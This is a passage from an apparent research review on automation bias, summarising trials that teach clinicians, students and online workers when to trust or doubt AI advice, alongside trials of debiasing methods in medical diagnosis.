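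Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, taught online workers about one particular simulated AI, which was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The workers answered questions about Wikipedia passages and could hand any question to the AI. An algorithm chose nine teaching examples, on the assumption that people treat a new case like the most similar ones they remember. After each example, the workers saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two more examples that marked the limits of the topic, and wrote down a lesson. They then answered 15 test questions without feedback, but could still read their notes.

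Only 25 of the 50 workers drew the right lessons. Some wrote, for example, that the AI was good at questions about "people", when it was good only at questions about musicians. Workers who drew the right lessons scored 63 out of 100 on the test and the others scored 54, although this may partly be because careful readers do better at both drawing lessons and taking the test. The taught group as a whole scored 58, the same as a group without teaching, but the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

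Two years later, Mozannar and others automated the lessons in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). Their program searched for groups of cases on which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group in words. In training, people tried an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read a description of its group. They were then tested without feedback. When the task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs, people who had the AI but no lessons were right 77.2 per cent of the time, and those who had taken the lessons were right 82.6 per cent of the time. The trained group also chose the AI's answer more often (25.5 per cent of the time against 16.5), so the lessons hadn't simply made people suspicious of the AI.

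It is less clear that the improvement came from describing the AI's weak spots. Another group practised on examples with feedback but no descriptions, and got 80.4 per cent right. The 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of training could easily be chance (p is about 0.25, calculated from the published averages and standard errors). Plain feedback on well-chosen examples may provide much of the benefit.

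The same method had no effect when people answered exam questions with the language model GPT-3.5. They got 74.4 per cent right after the lessons and 75.0 per cent without them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They use two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

coverage = errors in the group ÷ all the model's errors

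error ratio = errors in the group ÷ correct answers in the group

The minimum error ratio is 0.5, which means the model gets at least one case in three wrong. The table shows the results for two models that newer ones have since replaced.

| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of all errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics exams | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, health exams | 2 | 36.7% |
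| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | 1 | 11.2% |

A lesson on where a model fails can only help with errors in the areas it covers. Someone who learned GPT-4o's one weak area perfectly would still have no warning about 89 per cent of its errors. GPT-3.5 did badly in every branch of the mathematics exams, so the lesson would simply be not to use it for mathematics. This comparison of two models hints that better models fail less often and in more scattered ways. If so, there may be less to teach as models improve.

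Finding the patterns is also difficult. Stringham and colleagues tested whether automatic methods could recover weak areas they already knew about. The results were mixed, and the 2023 method was not among the better ones, so people may have studied inaccurate descriptions.

They also argue that the accuracy of people's final answers is the wrong measure. In their own user study, teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but did not make their final answers more accurate. The 2023 experiment shows how this can happen. People working alone got only 53 per cent of the exam questions right, against 73 per cent for GPT-3.5, so even those who knew when to distrust the model often had no better answer of their own. This is a reason for trainers to measure both how well people predict the model's errors and how accurate their final answers are. People who can predict the errors but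 still can't avoid them need a way to check the answer, such as a reference work or a colleague.

### Why feedback can fail

A good aid is rarely wrong, so people get little feedback on how they handle wrong advice. If an aid is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, more than half of its users will see no error in their first 30 cases. They will repeatedly hear that they were right, including when they didn't check. Feedback on outcomes can therefore reward people for accepting advice unchecked, the habit that training is supposed to break. A course can avoid this by using cases with many more errors than usual, as long as the trainer tells people that the error rate is higher, and an employer can plant errors in people's normal work.

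In many jobs, people learn the correct answer late or never. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give the example of a college that rejects an applicant on a model's advice and never finds out how that student would have done. The college can discover mistakes only among the students it admits. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that there may be no agreed standard for a correct answer when people ask a chatbot for advice on life choices or ethical questions. In these cases, a trainer can give feedback on whether someone looked for independent evidence, but not on whether the decision was right.

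Without feedback, people tend to judge an aid's accuracy by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed dating wanted to see their date again. Each person worked with one of three models and received no feedback. The first 20 cases were chosen because most people felt sure of the answer. All three models were right in 70 per cent of these cases, but they agreed with the majority's answer in 40, 70 or 100 per cent. The models then gave identical advice on ten harder cases, and people followed it more, even when it was wrong, if their model had agreed with them more often earlier. This is dangerous when people and the model make the same mistake, as in case 10 of the X-ray example, because their agreement makes the model look more accurate.

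In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50 or 80 per cent of them. How much people then relied on the model depended on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a significant effect. They received no further feedback during the last ten cases, so they carried the information over, though only for a few minutes. An organisation that can't give feedback on every case can still audit a sample and tell staff the result.

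Feedback may also push people too far towards rejecting advice. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people tended to rely heavily on the chatbot at first and changed mainly by losing trust when it was wrong, not by gaining trust when it was right. If a course on automation bias reported only the wrong advice that people accepted, the doctor with the ten X-rays would hear about case 8 but not cases 6 and 7, where she should have listened to the AI.

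The more accurate the aid, the less right advice people have to reject before they lose the benefit of accepting less wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right in 95 per cent of yes-or-no cases, and people cut the share of its wrong advice that they accept from 60 to 40 per cent. They gain nothing overall if they also reject just over one percentage point more of the right advice. A reliance record should therefore always include the right advice that people turned down.

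## Teaching doctors to counter their own reasoning biases

Medical teachers were trying to teach doctors to avoid biased reasoning well before most doctors had AI advice. Most of their trials gave participants no machine advice, so the results apply to automation bias only by analogy. But two of the main trials tested people a week or more after the teaching, which few experiments on automated aids have done.

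The teaching relies on a distinction between fast thinking, in which a doctor recognises a disease much as she recognises a face, and slow thinking, in which she works through the evidence step by step. Fast thinking is usually accurate but can go wrong in predictable ways. Availability bias is the tendency to choose a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose* (2014), 38 residents (qualified doctors training in a speciality) read a Wikipedia entry about one of two diseases. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled that disease but were something else, and 0.70 on cases that resembled the other one. Search satisficing is the tendency to stop looking after finding one problem, and so miss a second.

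The emergency physician Pat Croskerry has catalogued 32 biases in doctors' reasoning. He and others argue that students can learn metacognition, or monitoring their own thinking. They would learn to recognise situations in which a bias is likely, then stop and reconsider.

### Two exercises on one patient

In a case adapted from *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (2021), a man comes to an emergency department with chest pain and shortness of breath. His family doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, but the man is having a heart attack. The pain is squeezing and spreads to his left arm. His legs aren't swollen, and he hasn't had surgery recently.

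A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes the doctor question her first diagnosis. Unlike the cognitive forcing functions described earlier, which build a pause into the screen, it usually works only if she remembers to use it. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested one called SLOW. Its four prompts might work like this:

1. "Sure?" The doctor realises that she is thinking of an embolism mainly because the family doctor did.
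2. "Look/Lacking/Link." She goes back over the findings and notices that nobody has done an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity.
3. "Opposite." She supposes that it is not an embolism and asks what else could cause these symptoms.
4. "Worst case scenario." A heart attack could kill him, so she orders the ECG.

Structured reflection has the doctor write down the evidence for each possible diagnosis, rank them and then decide. For this patient, her notes might look like this:

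| Diagnosis | Findings for it | Findings against it | Expected but absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | Chest pain, breathlessness | Squeezing pain that spreads to the arm | Swollen leg, recent surgery |
| Heart attack | Chest pain, breathlessness, squeezing pain that spreads to the arm | None | None so far, but the ECG is still to come |

The prompts are the same for every patient, but the table only helps a doctor who knows which symptoms distinguish the two diseases. Chest pain and breathlessness fit both, so filling in the table won't help her unless she knows that squeezing pain spreading to the arm is more typical of a heart attack.

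### Trials of forcing strategies

Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught cognitive forcing strategies to medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation (*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, 2014). In the first week, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar on availability bias and search satisficing, where they practised on cases and got feedback. Another 46 were given that time for private study. The students took the test more than three weeks later, as part of the exam at the end of the rotation.

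Two test cases had a second diagnosis to find, such as a dislocated finger joint as well as a broken bone in the hand. In these cases, 52 per cent of the trained students and 48 per cent of the others looked for a second diagnosis. In two other cases, the obvious common diagnosis was wrong, and 45 per cent of each group found the correct, uncommon one.

In the study's two cases with no second diagnosis, 64 per cent of the trained students and 77 per cent of the others named one anyway. Both groups were more likely to report a second problem when there wasn't one than when there was, so they couldn't tell when to suspect one.

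This is fairly good evidence against a large benefit but not a small one, because the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points and would often have missed a smaller one. Students were also not assigned at random; the first eight rotations received the training and the next three did not. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that novices may already reason slowly, which would leave little hasty pattern recognition to correct, and that experienced doctors might benefit more.

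The SLOW trial, whose participants were nearly all qualified doctors, gives little support to that idea. O'Sullivan and Schofield had them solve ten cases online and randomly assigned some to work through the tool after each case. Those who used it got 2.8 cases right on average, compared with 3.1 for the others. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.94 cases worse to 0.45 better, so a gain of even half a case in ten is unlikely. However, about three quarters of the people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers. Those who remained did not take significantly longer with the tool, so they may have clicked through the prompts without thinking.

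Doctors who tried SLOW in separate interviews liked it, and the researchers judged that it had improved their thinking. Evidence for courses on bias is often of this kind. In *The Misdiagnosis Tracker* (2025), students' average confidence in recognising cognitive bias rose from 2.9 to 4.5 after a course, but this doesn't show they made fewer errors.

Some trials have had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about cognitive errors and ways to counter them. They then made fewer errors in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children, on written cases designed to provoke those errors. Jenkins's training covered only one diagnostic problem, so it may also have taught participants about the disorder. In Malaysia, Chew and colleagues gave final-year students a tutorial on biases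 with a checklist. The students did significantly better than a comparison group on five cases with common biases built in, though the study was a quasi-experiment without full random assignment. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) cites this result in recommending such teaching.

### Reflecting on the case at hand

Structured reflection has a better record, but most trials told doctors to use it on the spot. Those trials can show whether reflecting helps, but they didn't test whether doctors who have learned the method will use it on their own.

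Sílvia Mamede's group ran the best-known experiment, *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), with 36 residents in Rotterdam. The residents first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which looked like earlier ones but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the other four. Their score on the look-alike cases rose to 2.03 after they reviewed them using structured reflection.

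The first-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the other cases, so a recent similar case doesn't always mislead. Reflection raised their score on the look-alikes too, to 2.31. But no group reviewed the cases again without the reflection procedure, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look alone.

*Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 186 students to give their first impression of four cases or to complete a reflection table with two or six alternative diagnoses. First impressions were right 47 per cent of the time. The final diagnoses of students who reflected were right 42 per cent of the time with the short table and 41 per cent with the long one, and neither result differed significantly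 from that of the first-impression group.

Reflection did make the students think of the right diagnosis, which was among those they wrote down in about 70 per cent of cases, but they often chose another. More doubt doesn't help people who can't tell which of their options is best. When the students changed their minds, they went from right to wrong 40 times and from wrong to right 30 times.

### Teaching what separates similar diseases

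Geoffrey Norman, a co-author of the seminar trial by Sherbino and colleagues, is among the researchers who argue that diagnostic errors come largely from missing knowledge. If they are right, teachers should instead spend the time on discriminating features, which are findings that point to one disease and not to a similar one.

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, tested this with 91 residents in Brazil. Each resident did a two-hour exercise, either on diseases that cause jaundice or on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea. For each case, they wrote down the findings for and against several diagnoses, underlined those shared by more than one disease and circled those found in only one. They then compared their answers with tables completed by four experts.

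A week later, in what seemed to be a separate study, the residents read a case of either viral hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed six new patients without being told to reflect. Three patients had illnesses that looked like hepatitis and three had illnesses that looked like bowel disease, but none had either disease. The table gives the average scores, where 1 means every diagnosis was right.

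| | Kind of disease they had practised | Kind they had not practised |
|---|---|---|
| After reading a misleading look-alike | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without reading a look-alike | 0.41 | 0.36 |

After a misleading case, practice improved the score by 0.16 (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.27), or about half a patient out of every three. This is one of the few results in this literature showing that teaching reduced errors on a later day. The comparison is fair because everyone spent the same time on the same kind of exercise.

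It is less certain that the exercise countered bias in particular. Practice also improved the score by 0.05 when no look-alike had misled the residents, and the difference between the two gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17, from the trial's comparison of the two groups' overall scores). The exercise may just have made the residents better at diagnosing the diseases they had studied. That would still be useful, but doctors would need a separate exercise for each group of similar diseases. Mamede and colleagues expect doctors to need these separate exercises and to have to repeat them for the benefit to last.

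A second experiment that year supports the link between knowledge and resistance to bias. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, showed 62 Rotterdam residents misleading cases, then tested how well they knew the features that distinguish the diseases. On four look-alike cases, the more knowledgeable half gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 for the other half. Both halves spent about 79 seconds on each of these cases, so slower thinking doesn't explain the difference. But the residents already had this knowledge before the experiment, and those with more of it may have been better diagnosticians in other ways.

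Checklists show a similar pattern. Scott and Crock (2020) compared different kinds and report that only those listing possible diagnoses made doctors consider a more complete set. In one experiment, a list of 25 diagnoses suited to the case significantly improved accuracy, but a checklist of questions about biased thinking did not.

### Bias or missing knowledge?

Supporters of bias training cite studies of real errors. One review of 100 diagnostic errors blamed only about 3 per cent on missing knowledge and most on faulty reasoning. Teachers still build courses on this view. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for residents (Ginsburg, 2025), attributes medical errors largely to "errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge".

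People who know how a case ended are poor judges of the reasoning that led there. In one experiment, experts on diagnostic error found twice as many biases in an account of a doctor's work when it ended in a wrong diagnosis as when the same work ended in a right one. They also hardly agreed on which biases were present. Bias is also hard to separate from lack of knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know that heart attacks can cause stomach pain may settle on gastritis too soon, and a reviewer could call that either ignorance or premature closure.

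Reviews of the trials reach different conclusions partly because they count different things:

- Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, found that cognitive forcing and guided reflection consistently helped. Much of the support for reflection came from doctors who were following instructions at the time.
- Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, pooled 26 studies of tools for use during diagnosis and found a gain of about 0.20 standard deviations. With a gain of that size, the average doctor using a tool would do better than about 58 per cent of doctors without one.
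- Wark, Drovandi and colleagues (2025), in *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, found improvement in 46 of 50 studies. But they included every kind of teaching in clinical reasoning, from virtual patients to X-ray practice, and some of the studies measured only what students said about their own progress.
- *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (2026) concludes that many current debiasing methods have little or no effect on accuracy.

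Debiasing courses outside medicine have a larger literature, with 54 randomised trials among students in a review by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025).

The medical trials support Norman's side on what to teach. A seminar on bias did not measurably reduce errors three weeks later, while an exercise on similar diseases reduced them after one week. But none of these trials compared a course on bias with an equally long course on the features that distinguish similar diseases, using the same test cases. The seminar's test was also harder, because it came later and the strategies were supposed to work on any disease, whereas the residents in Brazil saw new patients with diseases they had just studied.

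Knowledge isn't always enough either, as the experiment with a simulated chest pain patient shows. That experiment is the closest of these studies to automation bias.

### Wrong advice from a colleague

In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, 156 medical students examined a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. The patient told some students that his family doctor suspected a heart attack, told others that the doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism, and told the rest only that it was an emergency. Another 44 participants, all physicians, heard either the wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism or no diagnosis.

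| What the patient reported | Students who found the heart attack | Physicians who found it |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis | 92% | 95% |
| Heart attack | 94% | Not tested |
| Pulmonary embolism | 27% | 65% |

Students who heard the wrong diagnosis had an extra minute but asked no more questions than those who heard no diagnosis. Students who asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread were more likely to find the heart attack. All the students had listed the typical symptoms of a heart attack beforehand, but those who had listed these two symptoms were no more likely to ask about them. The Berlin students who followed a wrong diagnosis had likewise passed a test on the faults. A course on discriminating features should therefore make people practise looking for them, rather than only quiz people on what they are.

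Students who heard the correct diagnosis asked fewer questions than those who heard no diagnosis (a median of five versus seven). This resembles how people check less when they have a reliable aid. Asking fewer questions did no harm here because the advice was right.

Advice can also change how people interpret what they find. In an experiment by Nurek and colleagues, reported at the *2nd European Conference on Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (2018), 148 family physicians read a brief description, chose between a harmless and a serious diagnosis, and then asked for further findings. Those who started with the harmless diagnosis rated the findings as more favourable to it than physicians who saw each finding on its own did, which made them more likely to stick with it. A similar distortion could explain why some people in the Berlin simulation opened the right reading but remembered it as fitting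 the aid's wrong diagnosis. If so, judging the evidence before seeing the advice would help.

Search satisficing, or ending a search after the first finding, is similar to the omission errors people make with automation. A radiologist who confirms a nodule marked by an AI may stop looking and miss one the AI did not mark. The seminar by Sherbino and colleagues warned students about this kind of mistake, but the students were not measurably better at finding the second diagnosis.

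The analogy is weakest for learning when to trust advice. An AI advises doctors on many cases, so they can learn how often it is right, whereas the students heard one opinion from a doctor they knew nothing about. Many of the debiasing trials also used cases in which the obvious diagnosis was wrong, and such cases can't show the harm of rejecting correct advice. The students who abandoned correct diagnoses after reflecting in the 2018 experiment illustrate that harm.

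The exercise from Brazil would be fairly easy to adapt for software with a narrow job. If a hospital knows that its software sometimes mistakes heart attacks for embolisms, staff could practise on pairs of cases, one of each, find the features that separate them and compare their notes with an expert's. Software that covers hundreds of conditions can confuse too many of them for a course to teach every mix-up, so the course would have to concentrate on those that are common or dangerous.

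## Training clinicians to work with AI

*Implementation of AI in oncology* (2026), a systematic review, found that most AI projects gave users minimal or no formal training. In one project, trainee surgeons watched a one-minute video before working with the system. By contrast, a group in Lahore has run two trials with physicians who had about 20 hours of training.

### Wrong advice after a 20-hour course

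*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *NEJM AI* published the paper in 2026 under a slightly different title. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. For each case, they could choose to consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources.

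The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to see ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they inserted errors into three of them. A registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but serious ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. In *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their first-choice diagnosis and sensible next steps.

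| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The effect of a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages suggest, because they include the three cases in which both groups had unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points on the reasoning score. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* also reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors.

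A 20-hour course therefore did not remove automation bias. The trial can't show whether the course reduced it, because every participant had taken the course, a limitation that *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out. These physicians lost 14 points on the reasoning score. If untrained physicians would have lost more, the course helped. If they would have lost the same, it had no effect, and if they would have lost fewer, it made physicians more trusting of the AI.

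To find out, researchers could randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the test, and give half of each group flawed advice. Suppose flawed advice lowers untrained physicians' scores by 21 points and trained physicians' scores by 14. That reduction of a third is about what Skitka achieved by explaining automation bias to students. Judging by the precision of the Lahore trial, a study would need about 60 physicians in each of the four groups, or 240 in all, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. With 22 in each group, the chance would be about 40 per cent.

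The course may also have spent time on skills that the test didn't require. The recommendations already contained the errors, so knowing how to write a good prompt could hardly help. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. If physicians go wrong mainly in how they treat advice in general, lessons on how language models work will leave much of the problem unaddressed.

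### What trained physicians gain from a language model

The same group's first trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, measured the benefit of access to a language model. In 75 minutes, 58 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained to use language models worked through up to six cases, either with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. Those with the model scored 71.4 per cent on average, compared with 42.6 per cent for those without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95 per cent interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about the same time per case.

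A course that made physicians too suspicious to use the model could therefore lower their scores a lot. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than trained physicians who used it, so even they didn't get its full benefit. But always deferring to the model would also have been a mistake, since physicians did better than it in 31 per cent of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed.

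The training may not explain the large gain, although an American trial without such a course found almost none. In Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians had median scores of 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 points (95 per cent interval −4 to 8), although GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

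However, the trials differed in more than training. Without the model, the American physicians scored 74 per cent and the Pakistani physicians 42.6 per cent, so the Americans had much less room to improve. The Pakistani physicians also had a newer model, GPT-4o. Either difference could explain some of the extra gain, and neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones.

Scores from the two Lahore trials aren't comparable. Physicians who received planted errors in the second trial scored 73.3 per cent, slightly more than physicians with the ordinary model in the first. This suggests that the second test was easier or that physicians could use the advice more readily, not that the errors were harmless. The first trial's score of 42.6 per cent without AI therefore can't show how physicians in the second would have done without it, so it's unclear whether the flawed advice was worse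 for them than no advice.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students who had not yet started clinical work to answer questions with correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. Students given misleading explanations did significantly worse than those given none, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement. According to Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students who read misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong, so they would have had little reason to check their answers.

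### Colour-coded advice for trained physicians

A third trial from Lahore is designed to test whether changing how AI recommendations are displayed helps physicians who already have AI training. Its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, listed it as recruiting in March 2026. Fifty physicians are to diagnose six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which contain planted errors. One group gets the recommendations in the standard format. The other first gets a figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, then a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence.

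Even a clear benefit in this trial would not be evidence that training works, because all participants must have had at least ten hours of it beforehand. A difference between the groups would show only what the display adds. Physicians see the colours while they are deciding, so they don't have to remember anything or judge for themselves which recommendations look doubtful. The researchers would have to test them again with the colours switched off to show that they had learned something.

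The design also can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the colours, because physicians see either both or neither. The colours might matter more, because they can show which recommendations to doubt and an overall accuracy figure can't. A high accuracy figure could even weaken the colours' effect by reassuring physicians, but it could also help if it persuades them to take the colours seriously.

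Separating the effect of the figure from that of the colours would take four groups: one with the standard format, one with the figure, one with the colours and one with both. A registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, uses this kind of design to estimate the effect of each of two features of how an AI's prediction is presented, one of them the display of uncertainty.

To use such colours, a hospital would need a confidence signal that is low when its own tool is likely to be wrong. If the tool is often wrong when its confidence is high, physicians will see a reassuring colour next to a wrong diagnosis, which could make automation bias worse. Training would still matter for those cases.

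### Practice for medical students

Medical schools have begun to combine teaching about AI with supervised practice. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a case on a purpose-built website. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and then ranked them again. They also rated how much the AI had influenced them.

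After using the chatbot, 65 students had a more accurate ranking, 26 had a less accurate one and 94 scored the same. Students who had done badly at first gained most, though some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose scores stayed the same. Students could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether their new ranking was more accurate.

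All the students attended the lecture, so the improvement reflects access to the chatbot and a second look at the case. It doesn't show that the lecture protected anyone, and about one student in seven did worse after hearing it. Hayden and colleagues recommend pairing this kind of teaching and practice with a debriefing led by faculty. The debriefing could use each student's record of the diagnosis they favoured before and after the AI's advice. A teacher could ask the 26 students what made the AI's answer convincing and which finding in the case should have made them doubt it. A later test would be needed to show whether they would then resist another wrong answer.

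Ong and colleagues describe a longer programme, studied by Xin and others, in which 372 senior students used AI tools during 12 months of hospital rotations supervised by experienced clinicians. The tools helped interpret scans and make decisions from patients' records. Students who engaged more with AI later reported higher AI literacy, and those with higher AI literacy later reported better critical thinking. These results are self-reported, though, and students who rate their critical thinking highly may still follow wrong advice.

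Studies of working staff have a similar difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (2026) surveyed nurses at one Romanian hospital. Nurses who had taken training in AI governance were more likely to use a warning system according to procedure, but the link weakened once the analysis accounted for their knowledge of AI law. The training may have made no difference, or it may have worked by improving that knowledge. A one-time survey can't distinguish these explanations, and nurses who follow procedure may still fail to notice when the system is wrong.

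Students don't always trust AI too much. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* summarises a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which students received diagnostic feedback labelled as coming from ChatGPT. Standard warnings that the feedback could be wrong did not meaningfully change their diagnoses. The students already gave it less weight than people typically give to advice. A course that only stresses AI's failures would address the wrong problem for students like these, who might gain more from learning when its advice is good.

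### Medical training is not AI training

In some studies that report that "training" protects clinicians from automation bias, the word refers to medical training. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ADIS, a program that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's medical notes and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians and medical students each judged four real cases, two with ADIS and two without. Eleven had completed their medical training and ten had not. None had any formal education in AI.

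| | Correct decisions, medical training incomplete | Correct decisions, medical training complete |
|---|---|---|
| ADIS off | 13 of 20 | 15 of 22 |
| ADIS on and right | 11 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| ADIS on and wrong | 0 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

When ADIS was wrong, the trainees made the wrong decision every time, while the fully trained clinicians were right two thirds of the time. Leroy and colleagues found a significant interaction between whether ADIS was correct and whether the clinician had completed training (p = 0.031). However, the comparison of cases where ADIS was wrong rests on only ten decisions, and an exact test on those ten gives p = 0.08. The published analysis also treated decisions as independent, even though each person made two of them with ADIS.

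One of the two cases that ADIS got wrong was also flawed because the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. ADIS suggested that the child did not. Four of the six people who saw this case with ADIS got it wrong, but so did three of the six who saw it without ADIS. Some people in both groups had evidently overlooked or discounted the sentence.

Leroy and colleagues call for AI-literacy training to accompany tools like ADIS. Their results may be a reason to try such training, but they don't show that it works. The study compared people at different stages of a medical career, who differ in knowledge, age and confidence as well as in how they use software.

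Experience was an advantage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), where wrong feedback from an AI lowered accuracy by 9.6 per cent among radiography students and by 4.3 per cent among qualified radiographers. The qualified radiographers also trusted the AI less. So students and junior staff probably need the practice most, provided that they know enough about the disease to recognise a wrong answer when they look for it.

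### Letting radiologists practise with AI errors

Radiology would be a good field for testing practice with AI failures. Radiologists read many similar images, experts can often establish the right answer from later tests, and a trainer can add a false AI suggestion to a real scan without endangering the patient. Yet trials that randomly assign radiologists to such practice are hard to find. The better-known experiments measure how much incorrect AI suggestions mislead radiologists, not whether training changes this.

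*Augmentation or erosion?*, one of the most recent studies, concerns omission errors. In an eye-tracking experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share they detected) fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. Readers also looked less often and for less time when the AI did not mark a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026).

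Experts quoted by AuntMinnie want radiologists to learn about automation bias. The eye-tracking results suggest that explaining the bias may not be enough, because the readers had no AI mark to question. In the Berlin experiments, practising with one kind of failure did not protect people against another, so practice for mammography should include both cancers that the AI doesn't mark and harmless spots that it does.

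Working with AI every day may not provide this practice, even when clinicians eventually learn what happened to their patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians saw an AI's classifications of patients, decided whether to give a treatment, and could see whether the patients recovered. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment. Digital Health Insights reports that the doctors failed to notice this and were no better at spotting the AI's errors than the lay people in an earlier study. Each treated patient's recovery was easy to mistake for proof that the treatment had worked.

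With few changes, researchers could turn the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described earlier, into a trial of training. RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* describes the experiment's first ten mammograms, all with correct suggestions, as a training set. A new trial could give half the radiologists the same ten and the other half a set with several wrong suggestions, followed by an explanation of each error. Both groups would read the same test mammograms some weeks later. The researchers wouldn't need a working AI, because they could script the suggestions, as in the original experiment.

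## Training pilots and drone crews for automation failures

Airline pilots usually go back to a simulator once or twice a year to practise emergencies and have an examiner check their performance. Few other professions rehearse failures this often. But the checks are fairly predictable because the rules require them to be standardised, as Landman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Airlines can make the training sessions just as predictable. Pilots who have been with an airline for some years may already have seen most of its scenarios.

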